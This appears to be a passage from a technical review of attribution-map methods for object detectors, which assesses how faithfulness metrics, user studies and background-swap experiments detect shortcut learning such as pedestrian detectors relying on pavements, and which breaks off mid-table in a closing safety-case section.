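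Petsiuk and colleagues conceded in 2020 that these scores assume the detector uses only the object. They wrote that for a biased detector, such as their own with the blue dots, a faithful map should highlight the context. Nguyen and colleagues also state the assumption, but still treat G-CAME's high scores as a sign that it finds the relevant regions. In the planted-square experiment, the D-RISE map that highlighted only the square outside the box would have counted as a miss, even though the square was a shortcut.

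A low localisation score isn't evidence of a shortcut either, because it can come from noise or from the floor value that D-RISE gives to irrelevant pixels. The score reflects both defects in the map and the detector's behaviour, and separating them requires a test that measures the detector's response.

Petsiuk and colleagues reported both kinds of score for every YOLOv3 detection in the MS-COCO validation set:

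| Score | D-RISE | Grad-CAM | Plain gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game, box (higher is better) | 0.9656 | 0.5232 | 0.7304 |
| Pointing game, outline (higher is better) | 0.8458 | 0.4209 | 0.5195 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.0440 | 0.0762 | 0.0464 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.5622 | 0.4050 | 0.4561 |

D-RISE had the best result on every score, but on deletion, where lower is better, it was only slightly ahead of plain gradients, 0.0440 to 0.0464. The small gap is surprising because the comparison favoured D-RISE. Petsiuk and colleagues measured the detector's response with D-RISE's own similarity score, which combines class and position, while the gradient maps explained only the class probability.

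The scattered specks in gradient maps may help their deletion scores and hurt their insertion scores. Removing scattered pixels can disrupt a network even if it did not rely on them, but adding a few specks to an empty image is not enough for a good insertion score. Petsiuk and colleagues do not test this explanation, and they give no scores for removing pixels in random order.

Despite such problems, a map can score better on insertion and deletion for finding the kerb. In the example with the 60 per cent kerb, suppose the detector's score starts at 1, the two contributions are additive, and the image has four equal parts. Following the faithful map means removing the kerb first and the pedestrian second, which gives a deletion score of 0.225. Following the map that highlights only the box means removing the pedestrian first. That map doesn't rank the other parts, so its deletion score is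 between 0.275 and 0.575, depending on when the kerb is removed. Lower deletion scores are better, so the faithful map scores better in every case.

### What a detector does with half an image

A drop in confidence during deletion may partly be a reaction to the damage to the image, as with D-RISE's masks. An experiment with robot grippers also seems to show that detectors can find objects that aren't there.

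Andres, Martinez-Seras and colleagues (2024), in *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models*, tested explanations of a YOLOv8 detector on photographs of people working beside a robot arm. No photograph contained more than one gripper. They removed pixels in the order given by D-RISE and recorded the detector's highest score for a gripper anywhere in the image. The average deletion score was 0.278. It fell to 0.006 when they counted only boxes that overlapped the original box enough.

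This difference is a factor of nearly 50, although Andres and colleagues call the differences between the two measures minor in this dataset. The image contained only one gripper, so the detector must have either reported another elsewhere in the damaged image or badly misplaced the box around the real one. It had trained on only 72 images, which may have made such errors more likely. A deletion score that includes these errors measures the detector's response to damage as well as the quality of the map.

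The colour or texture that replaces the missing pixels matters too, and papers don't always agree on what earlier work used. In their main text, Petsiuk and colleagues describe insertion as starting from an empty image. *DExT* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2022) says they used plain grey for deletion and started insertion from a blurred photograph. *ODExAI* illustrates deletion with black pixels and insertion with a blank image.

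Suppose a detector still finds a bus in a heavily blurred photograph with a confidence of 0.6. If insertion starts from that blurred image, the confidence starts at 0.6, and even a useless map can get a respectable score. If it starts from a black image, the confidence starts at 0. The wafer experiment with image classifiers showed that replacing black with blur can reverse the ranking of the methods. A published insertion score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the starting image, and a ranking that holds for only one kind of replacement is weak evidence.

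Insertion and deletion also resemble how D-RISE and D-CLOSE make their maps. Both methods hide parts of the image and record the detector's response, so the scores partly test how well the maps predict a similar experiment. G-CAME uses derivatives, which describe tiny changes, and could score badly even if it described those changes correctly. Nguyen and colleagues take D-CLOSE's high scores as a sign that its maps are "tightly aligned with the model's true decision process", but the scores can't show that much.

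The resemblance is partly fair to gradient methods, since engineers usually want to know about large changes, such as a missing pavement. But covering the pavement with a black patch is different from replacing it with road, and the detector might fail on the patch and succeed on asphalt, or the other way round.

### D-Deletion for scenes with several objects

Ordinary deletion has another problem when an image contains several people. If the test removes one pedestrian but records the highest "person" score in the whole image, the score stays high because the detector still finds the others. Andres and colleagues show this in a workspace with two people, where the deletion curve barely falls even when the first person is largely covered.

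Their remedy, D-Deletion, tracks a single detection. After each step k, it takes the highest objectness among the boxes j that have the target's class and overlap the target t by more than a threshold γ:

sₖ = the largest Oⱼ with class(j) = class(t) and IoU(Lₜ, Lⱼ) > γ

If no box qualifies, sₖ is 0. D-Deletion is the area under this curve. Andres and colleagues compared D-Deletion with ordinary deletion on photographs of a table where a robot assembles battery kits, with several identical batteries in view. Two of the methods they scored, LIME and RISE, come from image classification and give one map per class.

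| Method | Deletion, single batteries | D-Deletion, single batteries | Deletion, average of five classes | D-Deletion, average of five classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.755 | 0.281 | 0.200 | 0.084 |
| RISE | 0.766 | 0.436 | 0.286 | 0.147 |
| D-RISE | 0.621 | 0.031 | 0.245 | 0.034 |

Averaged over all five classes, ordinary deletion scores favour LIME and D-Deletion scores favour D-RISE. The D-Deletion ranking is more convincing for explaining a single battery, because LIME's map doesn't distinguish it from the rest. But the dataset has only seven images, and Andres and colleagues had also used some of them for training.

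The choice of measure also affects which settings look best. On the photographs with the robot arm, reducing D-RISE's grid from 16 by 16 cells to 4 by 4 improved the ordinary deletion score from 0.202 to 0.054, but the D-Deletion score got slightly worse, from 0.044 to 0.050. An engineer tuning D-RISE with ordinary deletion would choose the coarser grid for a gain that disappears under D-Deletion, which follows the right object.

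D-Deletion still has a weakness, because its IoU threshold turns a gradual change in the box into a sudden loss. If hiding a pedestrian's legs makes the box end at the waist, its IoU with the original is about 0.5. With a threshold of 0.5 or more, the person counts as gone even though the detector's confidence is still high. Reporting the confidence and the IoU separately would show which one fell.

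Andres and colleagues also found a clear conflict between localisation and D-Deletion. On the robot-arm photographs, they slid a window of 32 by 32 pixels across the image, hiding one square at a time. This method put 97.7 per cent of the map inside the box, against 10.7 per cent for D-RISE, but its D-Deletion score was 0.232, much worse than D-RISE's 0.044. The comparison is uneven because the window was too small to produce any explanations for detections of people, and the averages leave those cases out. A method that fails on people can therefore get a nearly perfect localisation score from the other objects.

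### DExT and the detector that is easiest to explain

In *DExT*, Padmanabhan and colleagues split insertion and deletion into 28 measures, one for each combination of three choices. The experimenter either restores or removes pixels, and tracks one of seven effects, such as the class probability, the IoU or the width of the box. To follow a detection, the experimenter either watches the same raw output throughout or searches the final detections for a match.

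The second way is closer to what a car would receive, but it requires a match with the same class and an IoU above 0.9. If a pedestrian's box is 40 pixels wide and moves 3 pixels sideways, the IoU drops to 0.86 and the measure records a class probability of zero.

The measures often disagree. For EfficientDet, guided backpropagation came last of four methods when Padmanabhan and colleagues deleted pixels and tracked the class probability of a single raw output, but first when they tracked the position of that output's box. No method was clearly best for both class and position on all three detectors. This makes sense because a map that highlights a pedestrian's head may explain the class well but the bottom edge of the box badly.

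In their abstract, they nevertheless name SSD as the most faithfully explained detector, ahead of EfficientDet and Faster R-CNN, whatever the explanation method. They suggest that SSD's simpler design may be the reason and call for further experiments. In the introduction, they say more cautiously that the measures overall don't identify any detector as more interpretable. EfficientDet did best on the randomisation tests that the same group later ran.

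Comparing detectors this way is risky because a fragile detector loses confidence quickly whichever pixels are removed. Suppose that removing pixels in random order gives a deletion score of 0.10 for SSD and 0.30 for EfficientDet, and removing them in the order ranked by each detector's map gives 0.08 and 0.15. SSD has the lower score, but its map improves on random order by only 20 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for EfficientDet's. Padmanabhan and colleagues themselves attribute a large gap between one-stage and two-stage detectors mainly to the sensitivity of the proposals, which is a property of the detector.

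A baseline would help here. For future work, Nguyen and colleagues propose a "skill score" that measures how much better a map does than a deliberately poor explanation. With random order as the baseline, the *DExT* experiment could show whether SSD's maps are better or SSD is just easier to disrupt.

### Scores from people

*DExT* also includes a study in which 52 participants each compared seven pairs of maps. For SSD, guided backpropagation with SmoothGrad ranked first both among participants and on the numerical measures. For Faster R-CNN, participants preferred integrated gradients with SmoothGrad, which had ranked third of four on the numerical measures. They chose the map they found better, and could not tell from the task what the detector had used.

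Petsiuk and colleagues asked people to compare maps from YOLOv3 and its less accurate version, YOLOv3-Tiny, for 242 objects that both had detected correctly. People preferred the more accurate detector's maps 50.2 per cent of the time and the other's 27.4 per cent. This is mildly encouraging, as it suggests that maps can reveal a difference between detectors that isn't visible in their outputs. But if the more accurate detector had been more accurate because it used the pavement, people might well have preferred the other one's maps.

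*Explaining Bounding Boxes in Deep Object Detectors Using Post Hoc Methods* (2024) compares explanation methods for autonomous driving. It argues that evaluation should be mainly visual and subjective because the explanations are visual, but adds a numerical measure to reduce bias. It attributes the poor appearance of some Grad-CAM maps on the driving images to the method's sensitivity to noise. That may be correct, but a map scattered over the road could also come from a detector that uses the road. Visual evaluation can't distinguish between these causes and tends to rate the map poorly in both cases.

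### Better localisation without better faithfulness

If localisation and faithfulness measured the same thing, improving one should improve the other. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, using a classifier that identifies three types of brain tumour in MRI scans. They trained one version normally and another with a penalty for differences between the Grad-CAM map of a transformed scan, such as a mirror image, and the original scan's map transformed in the same way.

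| Score | Normal training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game (higher is better) | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Share inside the tumour outline (higher is better) | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |

Localisation and insertion scores improved, but deletion scores got worse. A third faithfulness measure, which removes whole regions, stayed at 0.57. Akter and colleagues conclude that a gain in localisation should not be treated as a gain in faithfulness. Their evidence for this is modest, because insertion and deletion each changed by 0.05, less than the 0.06 to 0.07 by which they varied between the five data splits. The two versions are also different classifiers, so part of the change may reflect how they respond to missing pixels.

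The dataset itself provides stronger evidence. Akter and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a classifier can predict the tumour type from parts of the scan outside the tumour. For pituitary tumours, both versions were right more than 94 per cent of the time, yet the map's brightest point was on the tumour in fewer than 13 per cent of the scans. The maps may be poor, or the classifier may have used something other than the tumour. As with Odam-Train, training the classifier until its maps moved onto the tumour would not show which explanation is correct.

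### Needing a region and being able to use it

Insertion and deletion conflict for a different reason, which is that they test different properties. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) examined eight measures of faithfulness. One group tests whether disturbing the highlighted features changes the output, as deletion does. Another tests whether those features alone support the output, as insertion does. A third tests whether the numbers in the explanation predict how much the output changes. For three of the measures, Shanklin et al. prove that any two can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order.

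For example, suppose a detector gives a pedestrian a score of 0.9 on the full image. One map highlights only the pedestrian's body, and another only the kerb.

| Highlighted region | Score with only this region visible | Score with only this region hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Body | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Kerb | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The body supports more of the detection by itself, so the map of the body does better on a test that shows only the highlighted region. Hiding the kerb weakens the detection more, so the map of the kerb does better on a test that hides the highlighted region. Both results are correct, but the overall score subtracts the second column from the first, which favours the body and obscures that the detector depends more on the kerb.

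Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts usually arise because an explanation can imply several claims and each measure tests one of them, rather than from measurement error. The right measure then depends on the explanation's intended use. Their detailed example is the notice that an American lender must send when it refuses credit. The law and the notice's purpose help determine what counts as a faithful reason.

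This explains the kerb example, but not every conflict between detector scores. The misplaced grippers are a measurement problem, since nobody wanted to know whether the detector would find a gripper elsewhere in a damaged photograph. The choice between black and blurred pixels is less clear, and Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether it is part of the claim or the measurement.

Relying on a shortcut usually means that the detector needs something outside the box. Ordinary deletion tests this badly because most maps rank the pedestrian highly, so the detection is lost before the kerb is removed. A better test would remove only context, in the order given by the map, and leave everything inside the box untouched. If removing the brightest 5 per cent of the context lowers the confidence from 0.9 to 0.4, while removing a random 5 per cent leaves it at 0.88, the map has probably found a cue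 the detector needs. If neither removal changes the confidence, the detector may not need the context, or the map may have missed the cue.

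## Looking for shortcuts that nobody planted

Unlike the experimenters who planted the blue dots and the squares, an engineer assessing a finished pedestrian detector doesn't know in advance where to look. The cue might be the pavement, a shadow or the slight blur of one camera, and the engineer would have to recognise it as a shortcut in maps of ordinary street scenes.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help people find shortcuts they don't already know about. They still planted the cues so that they could check the answers, but they told only some of the people reading the explanations about them. Their networks were image classifiers, so the results apply to detectors only by analogy.

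### A hospital tag, a pair of stripes and a blurred background

In one task, the networks sorted X-rays of hands into five age groups. Adebayo and colleagues put a hospital's tag on the training images of the "pre-puberty" group. They trained other networks with a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background instead of the tag. They also repeated the experiment with knee X-rays and with photographs of ten dog breeds.

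To confirm that a network had learned the cue, they took images that it had assigned to other classes, added the cue, and counted how many switched:

spurious score = images that switch to the marked class / images tested

A network counted as relying on a cue if its score for that cue was above 0.85, and as normal if its scores for all three cues were below 0.1. This check doesn't use any maps, so it provides independent evidence for testing them.

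They then made maps with four gradient methods and compared them using SSIM, the similarity index from the randomisation tests. Three of their comparisons are relevant here. The "ideal map" highlights only the cue.

| Comparison | Image | Maps compared | Meaning of a high similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | With the cue | Relying network's map and the ideal map | A reader who knows the cue can confirm the problem |
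| Unknown cue | Without the cue | Relying network's map and a normal network's map | Nothing looks wrong |
| False alarm | With the cue | Normal network's map and the ideal map | A reader may blame a cue that the network ignores |

These are the results for the hand X-rays:

| Method | Known tag | Unknown tag | False alarm, tag | Known blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
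| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

Adebayo and colleagues treat values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. So a reader who knew about the tag could probably confirm that the network used it, but the maps were little help even to a reader who knew about the blur. A blurred background has no outline that could stand out in a map. Similarly, a car's detector might learn to associate pedestrians with the softer image of one camera.

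False alarms were common too. With plain gradients on the dog photographs, the similarity (SSIM) to the ideal map was 0.76 for the normal network and 0.71 for the network that relied on the tag. The maps therefore highlighted the tag slightly more clearly when the network ignored it. SSIM may exaggerate this problem, because the ideal map is dark almost everywhere and any mostly dark map will resemble it. But a bright tag on a map is still weak evidence that a network relies on the tag unless the reader also knows how bright it would be for a network that doesn't use it.

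Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown tag, but they suggest clearer support for this than their figures provide. On unmarked images, three of the four methods produced maps for the two networks with similarities between 0.32 and 0.42 across the three tasks. That is roughly "weak" on their scale, so the maps did differ. However, two normal networks that started training from different random weights might differ just as much, and the paper gives no figure for that comparison. An engineer also has no normal network to compare with, because the manufacturer would use it if one were available.

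*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, claiming in its subtitle that some explanations "may be effective" for detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a way to compare types of explanation on this task. But even a reliable difference between two networks' explanations would be of limited use to someone with only one network, who still has to see what is wrong with a single set of maps.

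### What two hundred readers noticed

Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They told one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. Some participants saw only the network's predictions, and others also saw one of three kinds of explanation: attribution maps from SmoothGrad, TCAV scores for how strongly the network's answer depended on chosen concepts such as floppy ears, or the training images that had most influenced the answer.

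| Explanation | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Relying network, not told | Relying network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The figures are median ratings. Among participants who did not know about the shortcuts, no explanation brought the median for the network that relied on them below the midpoint of 3. Even among participants who knew, only TCAV brought it below 3. This is probably because TCAV tests named concepts, so the shortcut can appear by name in the results, provided someone has thought to test for it.

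The SmoothGrad maps seem to have made uninformed participants more hesitant about the network that relied on the shortcut. Their median rating for it was 3 with the maps and 4 without them, while the normal network got 4 either way. That hesitation would not be enough to keep a faulty detector off the road. The medians also don't show how many participants identified the shortcut. About a quarter of the participants were machine learning researchers or practitioners, and another quarter had no familiarity with the field, so a group of experienced engineers might do better.

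The user study by Petsiuk and colleagues is less informative about shortcuts. In it, 32 people said which of two detectors' maps they preferred, and about half of the responses favoured the more accurate detector's maps, but nobody had to find a bias. The detectors also differed greatly in accuracy, with mean average precisions of 55.3 and 33.1 per cent, whereas a detector with a shortcut may be just as accurate on an ordinary test set as one without.

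A safety assessor mostly needs to predict what the detector will do in new scenes. Adebayo and colleagues cite an earlier study in which LRP maps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but gave them only limited help in predicting its output for new images.

### Sorting maps into clusters

A person who looks at maps one at a time may miss a pattern that affects a few hundred images out of thousands. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) addresses this with Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which automatically groups similar maps into clusters for a person to inspect. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended signals from people.

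Their best-known find came from PASCAL VOC, where one cluster showed that a classifier was relying on a watermark, a copyright tag in the corner of the picture, to recognise horses. Nobody had planted the tag, so this is evidence that maps can lead people to an unexpected shortcut. The tag was easier to find because it was visible, appeared in a fixed place, and affected enough images to form its own cluster.

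Petsiuk and colleagues tried clustering on D-RISE maps for MS-COCO and found no such anomaly. The clusters did separate some maps that were mirror images of each other, so the method could pick up differences in layout. How reassuring the result is depends on how often the same procedure would find a shortcut that existed. If P is the probability of a shortcut before the search and d is the chance that the search would find it, and if the search never raises a false alarm, then the probability after finding nothing is

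P(shortcut, given that nothing was found) = P(1 − d) / (P(1 − d) + 1 − P)

With P = 0.3 and d = 0.9, finding nothing reduces the probability of a shortcut from 30 per cent to 4 per cent. With d = 0.2, it only falls to 26 per cent.

Nobody knows d for the MS-COCO search, but Petsiuk and colleagues could have estimated it by running the same clustering on maps from their detector that had learned to use blue and yellow dots, then checking whether the dots formed a cluster. For that detector, the main paper shows average maps and a few maps of single detections, but no clusters. A fuller estimate would need several kinds of planted cues, including cues that change position or appear in only a few per cent of the images.

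How the maps are aligned also affects which shortcuts a search can find. Petsiuk and colleagues cropped their maps around each detection before averaging them, and they seem to have clustered the same crops. A tag in the corner of the photograph could then fall outside the crop or appear in a different place for every object. Aligning the maps by the photograph's edges would reveal the tag but blur a dot attached to the corner of each box. Uncropped maps would also make it easier to spot the problem with Hogan's traffic-light detector, whose map was bright only in the upper part of the image. Clustering the maps both ways would take little computation compared with making them.

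It is also not very surprising that the detector has no watermark shortcut. A copyright tag in the corner may help a classifier recognise that a picture contains a horse, but it doesn't indicate where the detector's box should go. Detectors are more likely to have shortcuts that help with position, such as kerbs and shadows, which blend into the scene much better than a copyright tag.

In 2026, Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy under harder conditions, using small sets of images in which the shortcut almost always accompanied the right answer. Many methods for removing shortcuts require labels that group the images by whether the shortcut is present. Delzer and Bender ran those methods once with the correct labels and once with labels from SpRAy. SpRAy performed poorly when the features were complex and when the groups were very unequal in size.

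Pedestrian detection has both problems. If 98 per cent of 1,000 pedestrian images show someone on a pavement, only 20 show someone in the road. The maps for those 20 may be too few and too varied to form a cluster, and the other 980 maps form one large group that looks like the normal way to detect a pedestrian. The horse tag stood out because many horse pictures lacked it. There is no such contrast when a shortcut appears in nearly every image of a class, even though this is the kind of shortcut that training most encourages the detector to use.

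### A missing cue leaves nothing to highlight

The 20 pedestrians in the road also show that the map can't highlight a cue that is absent from the image, a limit that better clustering can't remove. The hydrant mistaken for a bottle showed the same limit.

In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trained a classifier to distinguish sheep from cows. They put a red square in the bottom right corner of the training images of sheep and left the test images unmarked. The classifier learned to use the square, so it often mistook sheep without it for cows. For one of these mistakes, the Grad-CAM map mainly highlighted the sheep. A reader would think the classifier had based its wrong answer on the animal, and would see no sign that the square was involved.

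This can happen even if the map is perfectly faithful. Suppose the score for "sheep" is 0.3 from the animal plus 0.7 from the square.

| Image | From the animal | From the square | Total score | Share of the map on the animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep with the square | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 30% |
| Sheep without the square | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 100% |

The network is the same in both rows, but its map looks best on the image where it is most likely to fail. If an engineer makes maps for pedestrians in the road to check that the detector works without pavements, the maps may all be bright on the body because nothing else is left to contribute. The problem is visible in the total score, so the engineer should compare the detector's confidence on and off the pavement before looking at where the map is bright.

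A plain gradient map usually has the same problem. It is not multiplied by the activations, so it can be large where the activation is 0. But the neurons that respond to a red square are usually switched off when there is no square, and a ReLU that is switched off has a gradient of 0. Masking methods don't help either, because they can't hide something that isn't there.

Bacha and George look for the missing cue in the training images instead. For the misclassified sheep, they calculate the direction in which one more step of training on that image would push the network's weights. They do the same for each training image and measure how well the two directions agree:

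S = cos(∇L(training image), ∇L(test image))

L is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, and ∇ is its gradient with respect to the weights. A high S means that training on one image would also improve the answer for the other. Calculating how S would change with each pixel of the training image produces a map of that image. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and the map highlighted the square.

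They also tested the method quantitatively on small photographs from ten classes. They kept only the 20 per cent of a training image's pixels that the map ranked highest, trained the network on that image for one more step, and measured the change in loss on the test image. Across 1,000 pairs of images, the loss fell by 0.078 on average. When they kept a random 20 per cent of the pixels instead, it rose by 0.083. The maps therefore identify pixels that influence what the network learns, at least over a single step.

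This is promising for missed pedestrians, because the maps could highlight pavement in the training images from which the detector learned what a pedestrian looks like. But Bacha and George had planted the square, so they already knew that it explained the error. They show the maps for one misclassified sheep, and nobody who didn't know about the square tried to interpret them. A street photograph also contains many objects that contribute to the loss, so an engineer would have to separate the influence of one pedestrian from that of nearby cars and cyclists.

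### Pedestrians without heads or legs

Two recent studies are more relevant to traffic. One of them, *Semantically Grounded Explainability for Pedestrian Detection Using Anatomical Proportions and Grid-Based Visualization* (Galdi and Giot, 2026), compared a pedestrian detector's attribution maps with the effect of covering parts of the body. The detector was a Cascade Mask R-CNN trained on CrowdHuman. The test images came from drones flying over a university campus, so the view differs from that of a car.

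They made the maps with Ablation-CAM, which resembles Grad-CAM but weights each channel by how much the detector's score drops when that channel is switched off, rather than by a gradient. On average, the maps were brightest on the legs. Galdi and Giot then covered a part of every labelled box with its average colour and ran the detector again.

| Part covered | Share of the box's height | Average precision | Recall |
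|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 86.51% | 57.38% |
| Head | 1/8 | 81.98% | 55.09% |
| Legs below the knee | 1/4 | 79.83% | 54.53% |
| Lower half | 1/2 | 68.37% | 49.74% |
| Upper half | 1/2 | 35.25% | 30.22% |

Covering the upper half of the body did by far the most damage, although the maps were brightest on the lower half. The two halves are the same size, so the size of the covered area can't explain the difference. One possible reason is that the detector was trained on many people whose legs were hidden behind someone else in a crowd, but few whose upper bodies were hidden. It could then have learned to use legs as a cue when they are visible and still detect people when they aren't.

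Average precision normally can't exceed recall, the share of pedestrians found, but it does in these results, so Galdi and Giot must have calculated the two in different ways. The covered parts rank in the same order on both measures, however, so the main result doesn't depend on which one is right.

The experiment reveals little about the surroundings, because Galdi and Giot cropped every map to the labelled box before averaging, which removed any importance outside it. Even inside the box, the bottom quarter contains ground and shadow as well as legs, and a bright patch there could come from any of them. The loss of 51 points when the upper half is covered shows that the detector depends heavily on that half, so the surroundings and the legs together are often not enough. Covering the whole person would be a useful addition. If the detector still reported a pedestrian when only a plain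 rectangle on a path was visible, it would be relying on the path or on the rectangle's shape.

### Traffic signs in the wrong landscape

A map may correctly show that a network uses the background, but that use may not be a fault. Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) investigated when it is in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*. They generated six sets of synthetic images of German traffic signs. In three sets, each sign had its usual kind of background, such as a rural one for a wildlife warning and an urban one for a warning about children. In the other three, the backgrounds were random. Within each group of three, the sets differed in how much the camera angle varied.

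The task was classification, with one sign per image and 82 types of sign. The researchers trained three networks on each set and measured the share of the map that fell on the sign, using its exact outline rather than a box. They used two methods, Grad-CAM and the masking method KernelSHAP. These are the results for signs seen from the front:

| Network | KernelSHAP, random backgrounds | KernelSHAP, typical backgrounds | Grad-CAM, random backgrounds | Grad-CAM, typical backgrounds |
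|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | 65.9% | 63.3% | 54.7% | 58.7% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 63.7% | 61.9% | 81.5% | 68.7% |
| ResNet50 | 74.2% | 73.1% | 91.9% | 90.4% |

The column headings refer to the training images. All networks explained the same test images, which had typical backgrounds.

Training on typical backgrounds moved some importance off the sign, as expected. This happened in eight of the nine comparisons across all camera angles with KernelSHAP and in seven with Grad-CAM, but the KernelSHAP shift was at most 2.6 percentage points. For ConvNeXt-Small, importance under Grad-CAM moved toward the sign instead, so an engineer using it would have picked the wrong network as the one that relied more on the background.

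The absolute values are even harder to interpret. After ConvNeXt-Small was trained on random backgrounds, which carried no information about the type of sign, about a third of its KernelSHAP map was outside the sign. Someone who saw only that network would probably suspect a shortcut. KernelSHAP used a coarse grid of 7 by 7 patches, but with finer grids, even less of the map fell on the sign.

Sielemann and colleagues suggest that the signs' shapes may explain this. Recognising a triangle requires finding the edge between the sign and the background, so a network may need the pixels just outside the sign. To test this, they trained networks on signs of a single shape, which can't be told apart by their outlines. The share of the KernelSHAP map on the sign rose by 3 to 8 percentage points, usually more than the effect of the backgrounds. Those networks also had to distinguish only 25 types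 of sign instead of 82, so part of the rise may come from the easier task.

When trained on typical backgrounds with frontal views, ConvNeXt-Small made about 11 errors per 10,000 signs on typical backgrounds and 20 on random ones. When trained on random backgrounds, it made about 12 and 17, respectively. Learning the typical backgrounds therefore prevented about one error per 10,000 signs on typical backgrounds and added about three on random ones.

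Across all networks and camera angles, training on typical backgrounds consistently gave better results on typical test images, and the difference was statistically significant. Sielemann and colleagues conclude that attention to the background is not harmful in itself, and that whether it is desirable depends on where and how people will use the network. This is reasonable, but the task was too easy to show how much harm such attention can do. A network that gets 99.8 per cent of the signs right from the sign alone can gain little from using the landscape. A detector can gain much more from the background when a pedestrian is only 20 pixels wide, but errors about pedestrians in the road do far more harm than an occasional correct guess on a pavement does good.

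### Changing the background without guessing the cue

The accuracy comparison needed no map, and it did not require anyone to guess which part of the landscape mattered. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, had already used this approach on photographs of nine classes. They placed each object on a background from another photograph of the same class, then on one from a random class, and measured the difference:

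background gap = accuracy with same-class backgrounds − accuracy with random backgrounds

Both versions are made by cutting and pasting, so the effects of unnatural edges should largely cancel out. This is an advantage over comparing pasted images with untouched ones, as the Cityscapes cut-out experiment did. The researchers also trained networks on backgrounds alone. These networks classified 40 to 50 per cent of the images correctly, against 11 per cent for guessing, so backgrounds contain enough information for a network to use as a shortcut.

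A background swap can expose an unknown shortcut because the experimenter has to specify only where the shortcut might be. It would probably have exposed the blurred background that the maps failed to show in the experiment by Adebayo and colleagues. It can't find a shortcut on the object itself, such as a hospital tag across the hand or a reflective vest that nearly all the pedestrians in a dataset wear.

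Measuring the response also avoids penalising a network merely for using the background. *Time for a Background Check!* (Sehwag, Oak and colleagues, 2020) tested 32 image classifiers of very different sizes. The more powerful networks were more influenced by the background, but they were better at recognising objects when the background was removed or replaced. An engineer who chose between them by how much of the attribution map fell on the object might reject the network that performs best in unfamiliar scenes.

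Delzer and Bender's comparison includes another technique that could help with missing cues, the counterfactual explainer, which searches for the smallest change to an image that would flip the network's prediction. The change can add something that an attribution map could not highlight because it was not in the original image. For a missed pedestrian in the road, for example, the explainer might add a strip of pavement. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which adds such altered images to the training set, improved the classifiers most consistently in their experiments. Applying it to detectors would require realistic changes to crowded street scenes, and someone would still have to decide which changes should not affect the prediction.

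To check whether any of these techniques worked, engineers need images without the cue. Delzer and Bender had so few of these in their validation sets that they couldn't reliably choose between models and settings. With 20 pedestrians in the road, each additional miss raises the measured miss rate by 5 percentage points, so a detector that has stopped relying on pavements may be hard to distinguish from one that missed fewer pedestrians by chance.

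## Attribution maps as evidence in a safety case

A manufacturer with few photographs of people in the road might use attribution maps to fill the gap. Its safety case could then say: "This pedestrian detector relies on pedestrians, as the maps show." That sounds like one observation, but it rests on five premises:

1. The maps reflect what the detector computed.
2. If the detector relied on the surroundings, the maps would show it.
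3. The images represent the conditions in which the car will drive.
4. Reviewers read the maps correctly.
5. If the important regions lie on the pedestrian, the detector will still find that pedestrian when the surroundings change.

If a reviewer is 90 per cent sure of each of the five premises and the doubts about them are independent, the reviewer should be only 59 per cent sure that all five hold. If the doubts are related, the figure could be anywhere between 50 and 90 per cent.

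### How well the experiments support the premises

The randomisation tests help check whether a map reflects the detector's computation, but passing them only rules out maps that hardly depend on what the detector learned. Later processing, such as EIVE's way of combining layers, can still alter the map. Stronger evidence would be a test showing that removing the highlighted region degrades the detection more than removing an equal area elsewhere.

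A map can also omit a cue even when everything it shows is correct. G-CAME suppresses whatever lies far from the box, and D-RISE's default grid merges a distant pedestrian with the pavement. The experiments with planted dots and squares are the most direct tests of whether a map reveals a cue, but neither measured how often it did.

The choice of images matters as much as their number. If nearly all the pedestrians in a collection are on pavements, nearly all the pedestrian maps will be of people on pavements too. Maps normally explain detections, so the reviewer sees no maps for pedestrians the detector missed unless the engineers use labelled boxes as targets, as D-RISE allows.

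The study of unknown shortcuts gives little reason for confidence in the reviewers, since maps made participants who had not been told about the shortcut only slightly more hesitant about a faulty classifier. A manufacturer's reviewers would know to check whether the detector relies on pavements, but probably not whether it relies on the blur of one particular camera.

Even a perfect attribution map that shows the pedestrian is important does not guarantee that the detector will behave safely elsewhere. Suppose a detector reports a pedestrian when its confidence is at least 0.5, and the person and the pavement contribute additively to that confidence.

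| Pedestrian | From the person | From the pavement | Confidence | Share of the map on the person | Confidence without the pavement |
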